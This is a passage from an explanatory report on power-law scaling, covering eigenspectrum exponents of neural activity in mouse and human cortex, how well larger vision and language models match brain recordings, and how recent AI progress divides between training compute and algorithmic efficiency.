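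The derivation has the same mathematical basis as the smoothness argument for V1. Bahri and colleagues note that if the data vary in d ways, a smooth model's spectral exponent must be at least 1 + t/d, where t measures how smooth the model is. With t = 2, this is the minimum that Stringer and colleagues derived for neurons. A model with the minimum spectral exponent has a data exponent of t/d on an arbitrary task, so it learns more slowly when the data vary in more ways.

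Experiments support the theory best where its assumptions hold. The predicted relation held for models with random, fixed features on images of handwritten digits. When one deep network learned to imitate another, the exponents were close to 4/d, as a version of the theory predicts. The relation to d was less clear for networks trained on standard photograph collections. These networks change their features as they learn, and the learned features gave steeper learning curves than random ones. The theory is an alternative to the accounts based on language statistics and universality described earlier, and like them, it is difficult to extend from simplified models to real ones.

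The recordings don't establish that it applies to a mouse. They show how V1 responds to images, but not how quickly a mouse learns a task from those responses. There is also no reason to think that the rest of the brain reads V1 by fitting one weight to each pattern.

### One set of recordings, several exponents

Stringer and colleagues made their data public, and other teams have since reanalysed the responses to natural images.

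| Analysis | What it measured | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | Response to images | 1.01 |
| Gauthaman and colleagues | Response to images | 1.19 |
| Pospisil and Pillow | Response to images, first ten patterns | About 0.5 |
| Pospisil and Pillow | Response to images, remaining patterns | 1.20 |
| Morales and colleagues | All activity | 0.73 |

Pospisil and Pillow (2024) made the most direct challenge in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. The original method finds the patterns from noisy responses, so the directions it finds are tilted away from the true ones. They tested the effect of this error by simulating recordings with a known exponent and realistic noise. The original method consistently underestimated the exponent, while their own method, which doesn't estimate the individual directions, recovered it correctly.

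When they applied their method to the real recordings, no single power law fitted. A "broken" power law, with a shallow slope for about the first ten patterns and a steeper one after that, fitted better in all seven recordings. On this curve, 357 patterns account for three-quarters of the variance, compared with 902 if the exponent is 1 throughout. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), adds that models of V1 predict these dominant patterns at least 25% better than they predict single neurons.

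An exponent of 1.2 still satisfies the smoothness limit, but it contradicts the claim that V1 sits right at the limit, carrying as much information as a smooth code can. Under the learning formula, halving the error on an arbitrary task takes 32 times as much data with a spectral exponent of 1.2, but more than 10^30 times as much with an exponent of 1.01. The second figure shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows that an error of 0.2 in a spectral exponent can greatly change how much data the formula predicts is needed.

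Broken power laws are easy to miss because almost any steadily falling curve looks fairly straight on a log-log plot. Researchers often judge the fit by r², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. But a straight line through evenly spaced points on a curve that starts out flat and steepens at a constant rate gives an r² of about 0.94, even though the curve has no single exponent. The original analysis also fitted a line only to patterns 11 to 500, which left out the first ten, which Pospisil and Pillow found to be different.

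Sample size is another limit. A recording of 10,000 neurons responding to 2,800 images can't reveal more than 2,800 patterns, however many the brain uses. With too few samples, even unrelated neurons appear correlated by chance, which makes the largest patterns look larger than they are and the smallest look smaller.

### Do regions differ?

Morales and colleagues compared 16 regions of the mouse brain, including areas of the cortex, hippocampus and thalamus, using recordings of at least 128 neurons in each. The exponent averaged 0.84 while the mice rested, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across regions, and was similar during a task. The researchers call this scaling "quasi-universal", meaning that the exponents vary only within a narrow range.

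The smoothness rule applies only to the response to a stimulus. These recordings also include everything else the neurons were doing, so values below 1 don't break the rule. When Morales and colleagues separated image-related activity from background activity in the V1 data, the image-related part had an exponent above 1, and the background had one slightly below the 0.73 for all activity. Researchers therefore can't compare an exponent from a resting animal with one from an animal looking at pictures.

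A newer comparison found similar exponents in most places, but a lower one in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, recorded thousands of neurons in mice sitting in complete darkness. The exponent was 0.7 to 0.85 in the cortex and in recordings from across the brain, but 0.4 to 0.5 in CA1. Neurons in CA1 behaved almost independently, which might suit a region that stores many separate memories. Morales and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.78 there. The two studies used different recording techniques and noise corrections, and no one has yet shown which explains the difference.

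Pachitariu and colleagues also found that earlier estimates of the exponent for spontaneous activity, 1 to 1.2, were too high, partly because of the method used to remove noise. Pospisil and Pillow had found that estimates for responses to images were biased too low. Noise can evidently bias an estimate in either direction, so a correction that works for one kind of recording may not work for another.

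The evidence from humans is mixed. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports power laws in several visual regions and in every person studied. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) also finds them in most visual areas, but not in some higher ones, including parts of the temporal lobe. Activity in those areas still had many dimensions, but a definite set of patterns held most of the information, without the long tail of a power law. The study counted any fit with an r² above 0.6 as a power law. Because that test is lenient, the study's evidence against power laws in some areas is more convincing than its evidence for them in the rest.

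Activity exponents are similar across the mouse cortex, whereas the structural exponents in earlier sections differ widely between regions and lineages. This similarity doesn't show that every region uses the same learning method, because randomly connected networks can produce similar exponents.

### Up to a million neurons

The tail of the spectrum gets longer in larger recordings. Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory recorded up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex at once, and the number of patterns it could distinguish from noise kept rising with the number of neurons. About half the variance lay in 16 patterns related to behaviour. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the patterns had no connection to the animals' spontaneous movements or to anything they sensed, and Vaziri said their purpose was still unknown.

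*Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* seems to disagree, reporting that dimensionality grows more slowly than the number of neurons, but it uses a different measure, the participation ratio. This is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the individual activity patterns. It equals the number of neurons if all patterns have the same variance, and 1 if a single pattern has all the variance.

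The two results can both be true, because when variance follows a power law, the number of dimensions the brain uses depends on how they are counted. If the exponent is exactly 1, going from 10,000 recorded neurons to a million only doubles the participation ratio, from about 58 to about 126, because the ratio depends mostly on the largest patterns. The number of patterns needed to account for half the variance rises tenfold, from 75 to 750, and the total number of patterns can rise a hundredfold.

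Both results come from recording more of the same brain, so the trend doesn't show that a larger brain would encode more.

### Comparing species and networks

If an exponent near 1 is a general rule for vision, it should appear in other species. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found a value close to 1 in macaques, though from only 166 neurons (*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*). Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) found 1.19 in mice but 1.85 in people, and concluded that the exponent isn't universal (*Universality in mouse and human visual cortex*).

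The human figure comes from brain scans, in which each measurement combines the activity of many neurons. This blurs the finest patterns, so it could steepen the spectrum even if human neurons were just like those of mice. Gauthaman and colleagues therefore replaced rank on the horizontal axis with spatial scale, a measure of how large an area of cortex tends to be active together. The variance then grew as the 5.36 power of spatial scale in people and the 5.27 power in mice. This suggests that part of the difference between the species comes from the measurements, although the match is less exact than it looks because the mouse figure has an uncertainty of 1.14.

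Townley and Bonner (2024) note in *Investigating power laws in neural network models of visual cortex* that artificial networks trained on images also have power-law spectra. The exponents depend on how the networks are trained. Kong and colleagues found that networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image matched the macaque spectrum better than ordinary networks did. That fits the smoothness argument, since such networks have to respond similarly to similar images.

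Even a network trained to predict V1's activity need not share its exponent. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) found that models trained to predict how mouse V1 neurons respond to video generally had steeper spectra in their internal activity than the real neurons did, meaning that more of the models' variance was in a few large patterns.

### One exponent, many possible causes

Even when brains and networks have similar exponents, the causes may differ. Morales and colleagues attribute the power laws in the mouse brain to criticality, a state in which activity neither dies away quickly nor grows out of control. They simulated a network of randomly connected units close to criticality and got an exponent of about 0.78, near the average for real regions. But they also describe a model by Morrell and colleagues in which the neurons have no connections to one another and receive some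 of the same changing inputs. That model produces roughly similar exponents even though it has no critical point.

Pachitariu and colleagues also favour criticality. In their model, random connections that are equally strong in both directions give an exponent of about 2/3, while connections with unrelated strengths in each direction give about 1.25. Intermediate networks can produce any exponent in between, so matching one in that range only weakly supports the model. A more useful prediction is that networks whose connections differ in strength between directions should produce activity that rotates through a repeating sequence of patterns. The recordings from mice in the dark showed almost no rotation.

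Noise in neural activity can also follow a power law. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) examines how the responses of about 20,000 mouse V1 neurons varied when the animals repeatedly saw nearly identical striped patterns. Its fits imply that the variance of this noise falls with an exponent of about 1.18, or 1.10 after correcting for the limited number of trials. The exponent for V1's response to photographs is between 1 and 1.2 in most analyses, so the signal and the noise in V1 have nearly the same exponent.

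## Do larger models become more like the brain in every region?

Larger vision models predict activity in the monkey visual system better than smaller ones do, but the gain depends on the region and soon levels off. The gain is greatest in an area that responds to whole objects and smallest in V1, the primary visual cortex. As the models grow, their mistakes keep becoming more like those of primates.

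The exponents here describe how quickly a model's match to a region improves with training compute. They can differ from the anatomical exponents for the same regions. For example, V1 grows faster than its input as primate brains get larger, but the match to V1 improves the least as models get larger.

### How researchers score the match

Brain alignment is how well a model's internal activity or behaviour predicts a brain's on the same inputs. No unit in an artificial network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers first have to fit a mapping that translates between the two.

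*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) used tests from Brain-Score, a public collection of such comparisons. For one test, experimenters had shown macaques 2,560 images while 168 electrodes recorded from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), which responds to objects. Gokce and Schrimpf ran the same images through a network and recorded the activity of one layer. For each electrode, they then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the layer's units that best reproduced its responses to 90% of the images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to the other 10%, averaged over ten different splits.

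Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1 with the recorded responses. Researchers estimate the highest correlation possible given this noise, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's correlation by it. If the ceiling is 0.8 and the model reaches 0.4, its score is 0.5. Squaring the score gives the share of the explainable variance that the model accounts for, which is about a quarter in this example.

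For the behavioural test, which needs no brain recordings, Gokce and Schrimpf trained a simple classifier to name objects from the network's activity and had it label 240 new images. They scored the model on how closely its pattern of confusions matched that of primates. A model that made no mistakes would not get a perfect score, because primates make some.

### Neural match levels off while behavioural match keeps rising

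Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks from scratch to vary size and data separately. The networks came from six families, and some were versions of one design that ranged from a sixteenth to four times its usual width. The training images came mainly from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and EcoSet, which has 565 categories chosen to reflect what people see around them. The smallest training sets had one image per category.

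The researchers fitted the scores, S, with power laws that approach a ceiling. With C as training compute in units of 10^13 operations, the fits were:

- Neural alignment: S = 0.48 − 0.55·C^−0.16
- Behavioural alignment: S = 1 − 1.4·C^−0.06

| Training compute (operations) | Predicted neural score | Predicted behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10^19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^21 (extrapolated) | 0.45 | 0.54 |

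The behavioural score improves more than the neural score even though its exponent is smaller, because each exponent describes how fast a score approaches its own ceiling. Ten times more compute closes about 31% of the gap between the neural score and its ceiling of 0.48, but by 10^19 operations that gap is only 0.06. The same increase closes 13% of the behavioural gap, which is ten times as wide.

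The behavioural ceiling of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula doesn't allow a higher ceiling, so the fit shows only that the curve had no sign of flattening in the range tested. If the curve continued to hold, a score of 0.9 would take something like 10^32 operations, hundreds of millions of times GPT-3's training compute. Rounding in the published exponent could change that estimate by a factor of 30 or more.

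The neural ceiling is also an extrapolation, and its exact height is less well established than its existence. A shorter version of the study by Gokce and Schrimpf, with about 300 models, estimated the ceiling for the average of all five tests at 0.51, about 25% above the best model at the time. With 600 models, the estimates were 0.46 (ImageNet) and 0.48 (EcoSet) from enlarging the training set, and 0.44 from enlarging the network.

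Adding images improved alignment with the brain more than adding parameters did. With ten times the compute, the best alignment comes from using about five times as much data and a network twice as large. The Chinchilla recipe for language models would increase both about threefold.

### The exponents by area

Visual signals pass from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT, and neurons respond to increasingly complex features along the way. Across the full set of models, more compute improved the match to behaviour most, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. Gokce and Schrimpf also published separate curves for each area from one group of networks: ResNets, a common convolutional design, trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from images without labels.

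| Test | Fitted ceiling | Exponent | Predicted score at 10^16 operations | Predicted score at 10^19 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| V2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| V4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| IT | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Behaviour | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

V2, V4 and IT have nearly the same exponent, so in each region ten times more compute closes about half of the remaining gap to the ceiling. IT gains more than V4 because small networks start much further below IT's ceiling than V4's, and the coefficient reflects this difference.

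We can infer very little from V1's estimated ceiling of 1.00, because the curve is too flat for the fit to locate a ceiling. With an exponent of 0.01, halving the gap to that ceiling would take about 10^30 times more compute.

The differences between areas may also come partly from the tests. The V1 and V2 scores are based on 315 images of textures, while the V4 and IT scores are based on 2,560 images of objects. The networks were trained on photographs of objects, which may favour the V4 and IT scores, and the regression for those areas had about eight times as many images to learn from. The comparison would be fairer if every area were shown the same images. A newer set of macaque recordings, the THINGS Ventral-stream Spiking Dataset, uses the same images for V1, V4 and IT.

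### Architecture matters most when data are scarce

ResNets and EfficientNets, two convolutional families, partly match neural activity before any training. Their convolutions apply the same small filters across the whole image, which resembles how early visual areas work. Untrained networks of every kind have almost zero behavioural alignment, so this initial neural match comes from the networks' design rather than from anything they can do.

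With little data, the most brain-like network was CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back into earlier steps, as brains do. Vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images, started with lower scores and needed many more examples. But all the families converged on similar scores as the data increased. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, an earlier study of human visual areas, also found that every architecture it tested did equally well after training and fitting.

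Neural alignment also levelled off in networks that learned without labels, and in 94 existing models, some of them trained on far larger and more varied datasets. Alignment depended on what the training images showed. Networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, fell below the curve for general object images, and training on more than a million handwritten digits barely improved alignment.

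A popular idea in machine learning is that large networks converge on one shared way of representing the world. Gokce and Schrimpf's results fit that idea, but the representation the networks converge on differs from the one in the monkey's visual system.

### Similar mistakes, different strategies

*Scaling Laws vs. Neural Laws*, a 2026 plenary talk at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, gives a less favourable account of behaviour. Its abstract says that models that equal human accuracy on ImageNet use very different visual strategies from people, and that the difference widens with scale. It adds that even the largest models perform near chance on some simple tests from cognitive science.

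This is compatible with the steady rise in behavioural alignment, because Gokce and Schrimpf's test compares which objects a model confuses, not the strategy it uses to reach an answer. A person might recognise a zebra by its shape and a network might recognise it by its stripes, yet both might mistake a zebra at dusk for a horse. As networks become more accurate, they also stop making mistakes that no primate would make, which could raise their behavioural score without any change in strategy.

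The abstract gives no figures, so it is weaker evidence than the published fits. The speaker proposed to narrow the difference by training networks on realistic video of moving objects and by adding recurrent feedback, and described the evidence for the video training as preliminary.

### Language models level off too

Researchers score language models the same way, but with a story instead of images. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) reported that predictions of human brain scans improve with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters improves them by about the same amount. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scale matters*, repeated the test with electrodes on the surface of the brain, which track the timing of activity much more precisely than scans do.

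Ten epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. Hong and colleagues ran the transcript through models of 82 million to 70 billion parameters and predicted the signal at 160 electrodes around the time of each word. Predictions improved with model size up to about 7 billion parameters, then stopped improving. One model with 66 billion parameters did worse than smaller ones.

The team also compared four models trained on the same text, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters. The larger models were significantly better at about a third of the electrodes. The benefit differed between regions:

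| Region | Did the 20-billion-parameter model beat the smallest? | Gain as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Middle and anterior superior temporal gyrus | Yes | Kept rising |
| Brodmann area 44 | Yes | Kept rising |
| Brodmann area 45 | Yes | Stopped after 1.3 billion parameters |
| Temporal pole | Not significantly | Stopped after 1.3 billion parameters |

The temporal pole had only six electrodes, so the study could easily have missed a real gain there. Four model sizes are also too few to estimate a reliable exponent for any region.

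Part of the benefit of size may be an artefact of the scoring. A larger model represents each word as a longer list of numbers, up to 8,192 in this study, which gives the regression more predictors and can raise the score even if the model has learned nothing extra. Hong and colleagues compressed all the lists to the same length and still found that larger models did better, though every score fell considerably. But *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes another study that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Size probably helps up to a point, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

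Other work also puts the plateau at a modest model size. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters are large enough to predict brain scans and reconstruct coherent text from them. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites a finding that alignment with the brain stops growing at around human-level linguistic competence. That would make sense if the brain's language regions deal mainly with language itself, because learning physics or law would then do little to increase a model's alignment with those regions once it had mastered grammar and word meanings.

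*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that the strongest transformers explain close to 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences, which leaves larger models little room to improve on that test. It also notes that larger models are worse at predicting a behavioural measure, people's reading times. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, and a model trained on far more text than any person has read may predict too many of those words.

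### Why does the match level off?

The four main possible explanations are noisy recordings, limited tests, the wrong training objective, and a real difference between networks and brains. The best evidence on all four comes from a larger study by the same laboratory, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026). It tested over 600 vision models on eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in macaques to brain scans and scalp recordings in people, and found that alignment levelled off in all eight.

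Noise in the responses used to fit the mapping may explain why scores stayed low for the noisiest recordings. Dividing by the noise ceiling corrects for noise in the test responses, but it doesn't repair a badly fitted mapping. With the same kind of linear mapping, scores averaged 0.25 for one set of scalp recordings and 0.80 for the new macaque recordings.

Scores also depend on the number of images used to fit the mapping from a network to brain recordings. A layer can have many thousands of units, and a regression can't find good weights for them all from a few hundred images. When Gokce and colleagues used more images, scores rose steadily, and this helped more than larger models or training on brain data. For four of the six datasets they examined, the fitted curve approached a perfect score, but these forecasts are shaky because one of the four datasets currently scores 0.25. Still,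 a score of 0.80 on recordings with 22,248 training images shows that the earlier ceiling of 0.48 isn't a fixed limit on how well networks can match a visual system. The recordings differ in other ways, so the number of images may not account for the entire gap.

Replacing the separate linear mapping for each subject with a more flexible one, partly shared between subjects, also raised the macaque score from 0.80 to 0.85, closing about a quarter of the gap to 1. But the average gain across the datasets was only 0.01.

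To test the training objective, the team continued training finished networks on a mixture of object recognition and real neural responses. For a small vision transformer, average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, closing only about 1% of the gap to a perfect score. The improvement had not levelled off with the amount of neural data available, so more recordings might increase the gain. Alignment also usually improved on other datasets, including ones made with different recording techniques, so the network had learned something general about visual systems. The result suggests that ordinary training leaves out something that the same architecture could learn.

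Different training objectives also seem to suit different regions. In the same study, a ResNet trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images did best on the electrode recordings, which include many from early visual areas. A model trained on both images and text had a similar overall score but did best on brain scans that emphasise higher areas.

A real difference between the networks and the brain is harder to test for directly. The networks process still images mostly in a single pass, while the brain deals with a moving world, sends signals backwards as well as forwards and combines vision with the other senses. Linsley and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks built for accuracy were becoming worse models of IT. Many architectures reach the same plateau, which could mean that they all lack the same thing, but we'd also expect this if the test couldn't tell good models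 apart.

Researchers could test these two possibilities by repeating the scaling experiment several times, using more images to fit the mapping each time. If the largest networks began to outscore mid-sized ones as the mapping improved, the plateau would have come mainly from the test. If all the scores rose together and the curves stayed flat, the networks would more likely lack something that scale doesn't supply. Measurement limits seem to explain much of the gap between current scores and 1, but nobody has shown that they explain why larger networks stop improving.

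### A low match is not a low ability

Brain alignment measures how similar a model is to the brain, and a system can be very capable without being similar to a brain. For example, a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person, but nobody would expect its circuits to predict activity in the human cortex.

In several of the vision results, a network's neural alignment did not track its ability to recognise objects. Untrained convolutional networks partly match neural activity but can't recognise anything. Among trained networks, accuracy kept rising after neural alignment had levelled off. When Gokce and colleagues trained the small transformer on neural data, its accuracy at naming objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9% as its alignment rose. The same trade-off appeared in all five networks they tested.

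An alignment exponent therefore can't replace a performance exponent. Scaling may still be making vision models more capable even though their neural alignment has plateaued, and a model's alignment score could rise without the model approaching human intelligence. Like a shared spectral exponent, a high alignment score doesn't prove that a network works the way a brain does. The regression can find a combination of units that predicts a neuron well even if the network and the brain compute that signal through different steps.

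## How much of AI progress has come from scale?

By the usual method of accounting, larger training runs explain a little under half of recent progress in language models, and more efficient use of computation explains the rest. Both shares are very uncertain. They also overlap, because some of the most valuable algorithms give their full benefit only in large training runs, and researchers need a lot of computation to find new ones.

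### Five sources of progress

Developers can improve a language model by increasing its training compute, which lets them train a larger network, use more text, or both. They can improve the text by gathering it more widely and filtering it better, or change the algorithms, meaning the network's architecture and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, they can train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. They can also let the finished model compute for longer before it answers, for example by writing out its reasoning.

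Most studies sort the sources of AI progress into only two categories, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. *AI software progress*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts better data and training techniques as algorithmic progress. Any study that compares test scores with training compute also counts gains from longer computation at the time of use as efficiency, even though that computation is a form of scale.

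Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better data and better model recipes separately. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

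Data quality may matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that research on models achieved little. They think its main contribution was to make large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking far too long. A comparison at small scale doesn't measure that contribution.

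### How researchers estimate efficiency

If a new method needs 10^24 operations to reach a level of performance that an old method reached with 6 × 10^24, efficiency has risen sixfold. Researchers can rarely compare methods this directly, because newer models are usually trained with more compute as well as better methods. They first have to estimate how much of the improvement the extra compute would have produced by itself.

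*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first puts 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. Any one test soon becomes too easy for the best models and no longer separates them, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 38 tests. A statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each test. An AI model's predicted score is 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, and rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

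They then related capability to training compute:

capability = s·ln(compute) + b

The slope, s, is the gain from compute when the method stays the same, and b covers everything else. To find s, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has four models of different sizes that share one training recipe. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times more compute raises capability by about 0.39. (This is not a performance exponent, because it describes a score on an invented scale rather than an error.)

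Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. Each year, developers could therefore reach a given capability with about a sixth of the training compute needed the year before.

The slope is the weakest part of this estimate. The three Llama generations gave slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and a lower slope makes the estimated efficiency gain much larger because it attributes more of the improvement to b. Ho and colleagues put the plausible range for the gain at 1 to 50 times a year. They also had too little data to check whether efficiency improves faster at some scales than others, so they assumed that it doesn't.

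Estimates also depend on which older models researchers use for comparison. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a figure ten times higher than Ho's central one. A reader objected that some of the older models, such as Grok 3, were trained with a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can match such models with much less compute even if the best methods have hardly improved.

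### Splitting one year's gain

To divide a year's progress between scale and efficiency, we also need to know how fast training compute grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train notable models rose 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency rises sixfold in the same year, the combined gain is equivalent to using about 25 times as much compute (4.1 × 6).

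Because the two factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. The base-10 logarithm is 0.61 for the compute factor of 4.1 and 0.78 for the efficiency factor of 6, for a total of 1.39. Compute therefore accounts for 44% of the gain (0.61/1.39) and efficiency for 56%.

Ho's capability scale allows a rough check. A 4.1-fold increase in compute should raise capability by 0.168 × ln 4.1, or 0.24. Adding 0.30 for efficiency gives 0.54, close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measured for the best models.

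The split changes with the slope, though:

| Models used to estimate the slope | Efficiency gain per year | Share from efficiency | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 50% | 50% |
| Llama | 5-fold | 53% | 47% |
| All three generations | 6-fold | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 68% | 32% |

Ho's range for yearly growth in efficiency runs from 1-fold (no growth) to 50-fold, which puts efficiency's share of progress between zero and about three-quarters. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at 60% or 80%, but this is a guess rather than a calculation.

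### Claude models under 10^26 operations

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of language-model scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had typically overestimated how many operations these models used.

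GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, so Kaplan's limit of 10^26 is about 330 times as much. If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since GPT-3, a typical leading model in 2026 would have used about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, or 14 times the limit. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, or about 47,000-fold over those six years, compute would account for at most 35% of the progress from GPT-3 to a Claude model under the limit.

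The limit applies to "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more computation, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong page. According to the same discussion, the figure includes reinforcement learning (RL), so Anthropic did not simply move the computation to a later stage of training.

The training compute figure for a model can also understate the compute used to produce it. Developers sometimes train a model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the smaller model's figure may leave out the compute used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate for this reason.

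### More ability from the same pretraining

RL can greatly improve a model without making it better at predicting text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

OpenAI's models show a larger effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 149. GPT-4.5, which had a lower pretraining loss than either, scored 137. Better pretraining therefore added about 10 points, while training to reason added about 22.

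Ho's scale, which draws on different tests, gives nearly the same ratio. GPT-4.5 and o3 score 0.32 and 0.74 above GPT-4o. At Ho's average slope, a gain of 0.74 corresponds to about 80 times more training compute, or from 40 to nearly 500 times with the slopes from individual Llama generations. But Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of only about tenfold for the general shift to reasoning models. These models also compute for longer when they answer, so RL doesn't explain the whole gain, and part of the compute moves from training to use.

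It is hard to say whether training models to reason counts as scale, because it was a new method that developers then scaled up. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that, judging by what people wrote online, companies were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

The timing of recent accelerations also suggests that RL mattered. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models, while progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same one-time gain from large-scale RL, arriving later, though many people attribute it to AI tools that help its researchers. Ho and colleagues found a similar doubling across the best models, from 0.35 to 0.69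 units a year, but they dated it to April 2024, before reasoning models appeared. Their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulations that had none.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important algorithmic improvements save different proportions of compute in different models, which makes efficiency harder to separate from compute. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

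They first removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, including newer ways to normalise signals, represent word order and adjust the parameters. Most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. With the improvements combined, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network, which is less than the 21.7 times suggested by multiplying the separate gains.

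The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The advantage grows because the transformer has a larger performance exponent. If the exponents for compute were 0.08 for the LSTM and 0.10 for the transformer, the LSTM's compute would have to grow as the transformer's compute to the power 1.25 (0.10/0.08) to match the transformer's performance. The transformer's advantage would then grow as its compute to the power 0.25, or tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

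The switch from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's also saves more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
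| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. A university laboratory with a small budget would then have gained less from a decade of better algorithms than from cheaper hardware. A large company would have gained about 170 times as much from the algorithms as the laboratory did.

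The figure of 352 is the least certain part of this, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. Early and modern transformers had nearly the same exponent, which fits Liu and Gore's view that improvements within this family of networks change only the coefficient. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out RL, so it can't show how much of the progress since then depends on scale.

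A dependence on scale might help explain why Patel and Han's small models gained only 1.9-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold for large ones. But Ho's test scores can also reflect RL and longer reasoning, which Patel and Han's pretraining experiments leave out. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies can keep some improvements secret, so their methods may also be better than the public recipes.

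### Why the order matters

When algorithms depend on scale, the split between them and compute can depend on the order in which we count them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

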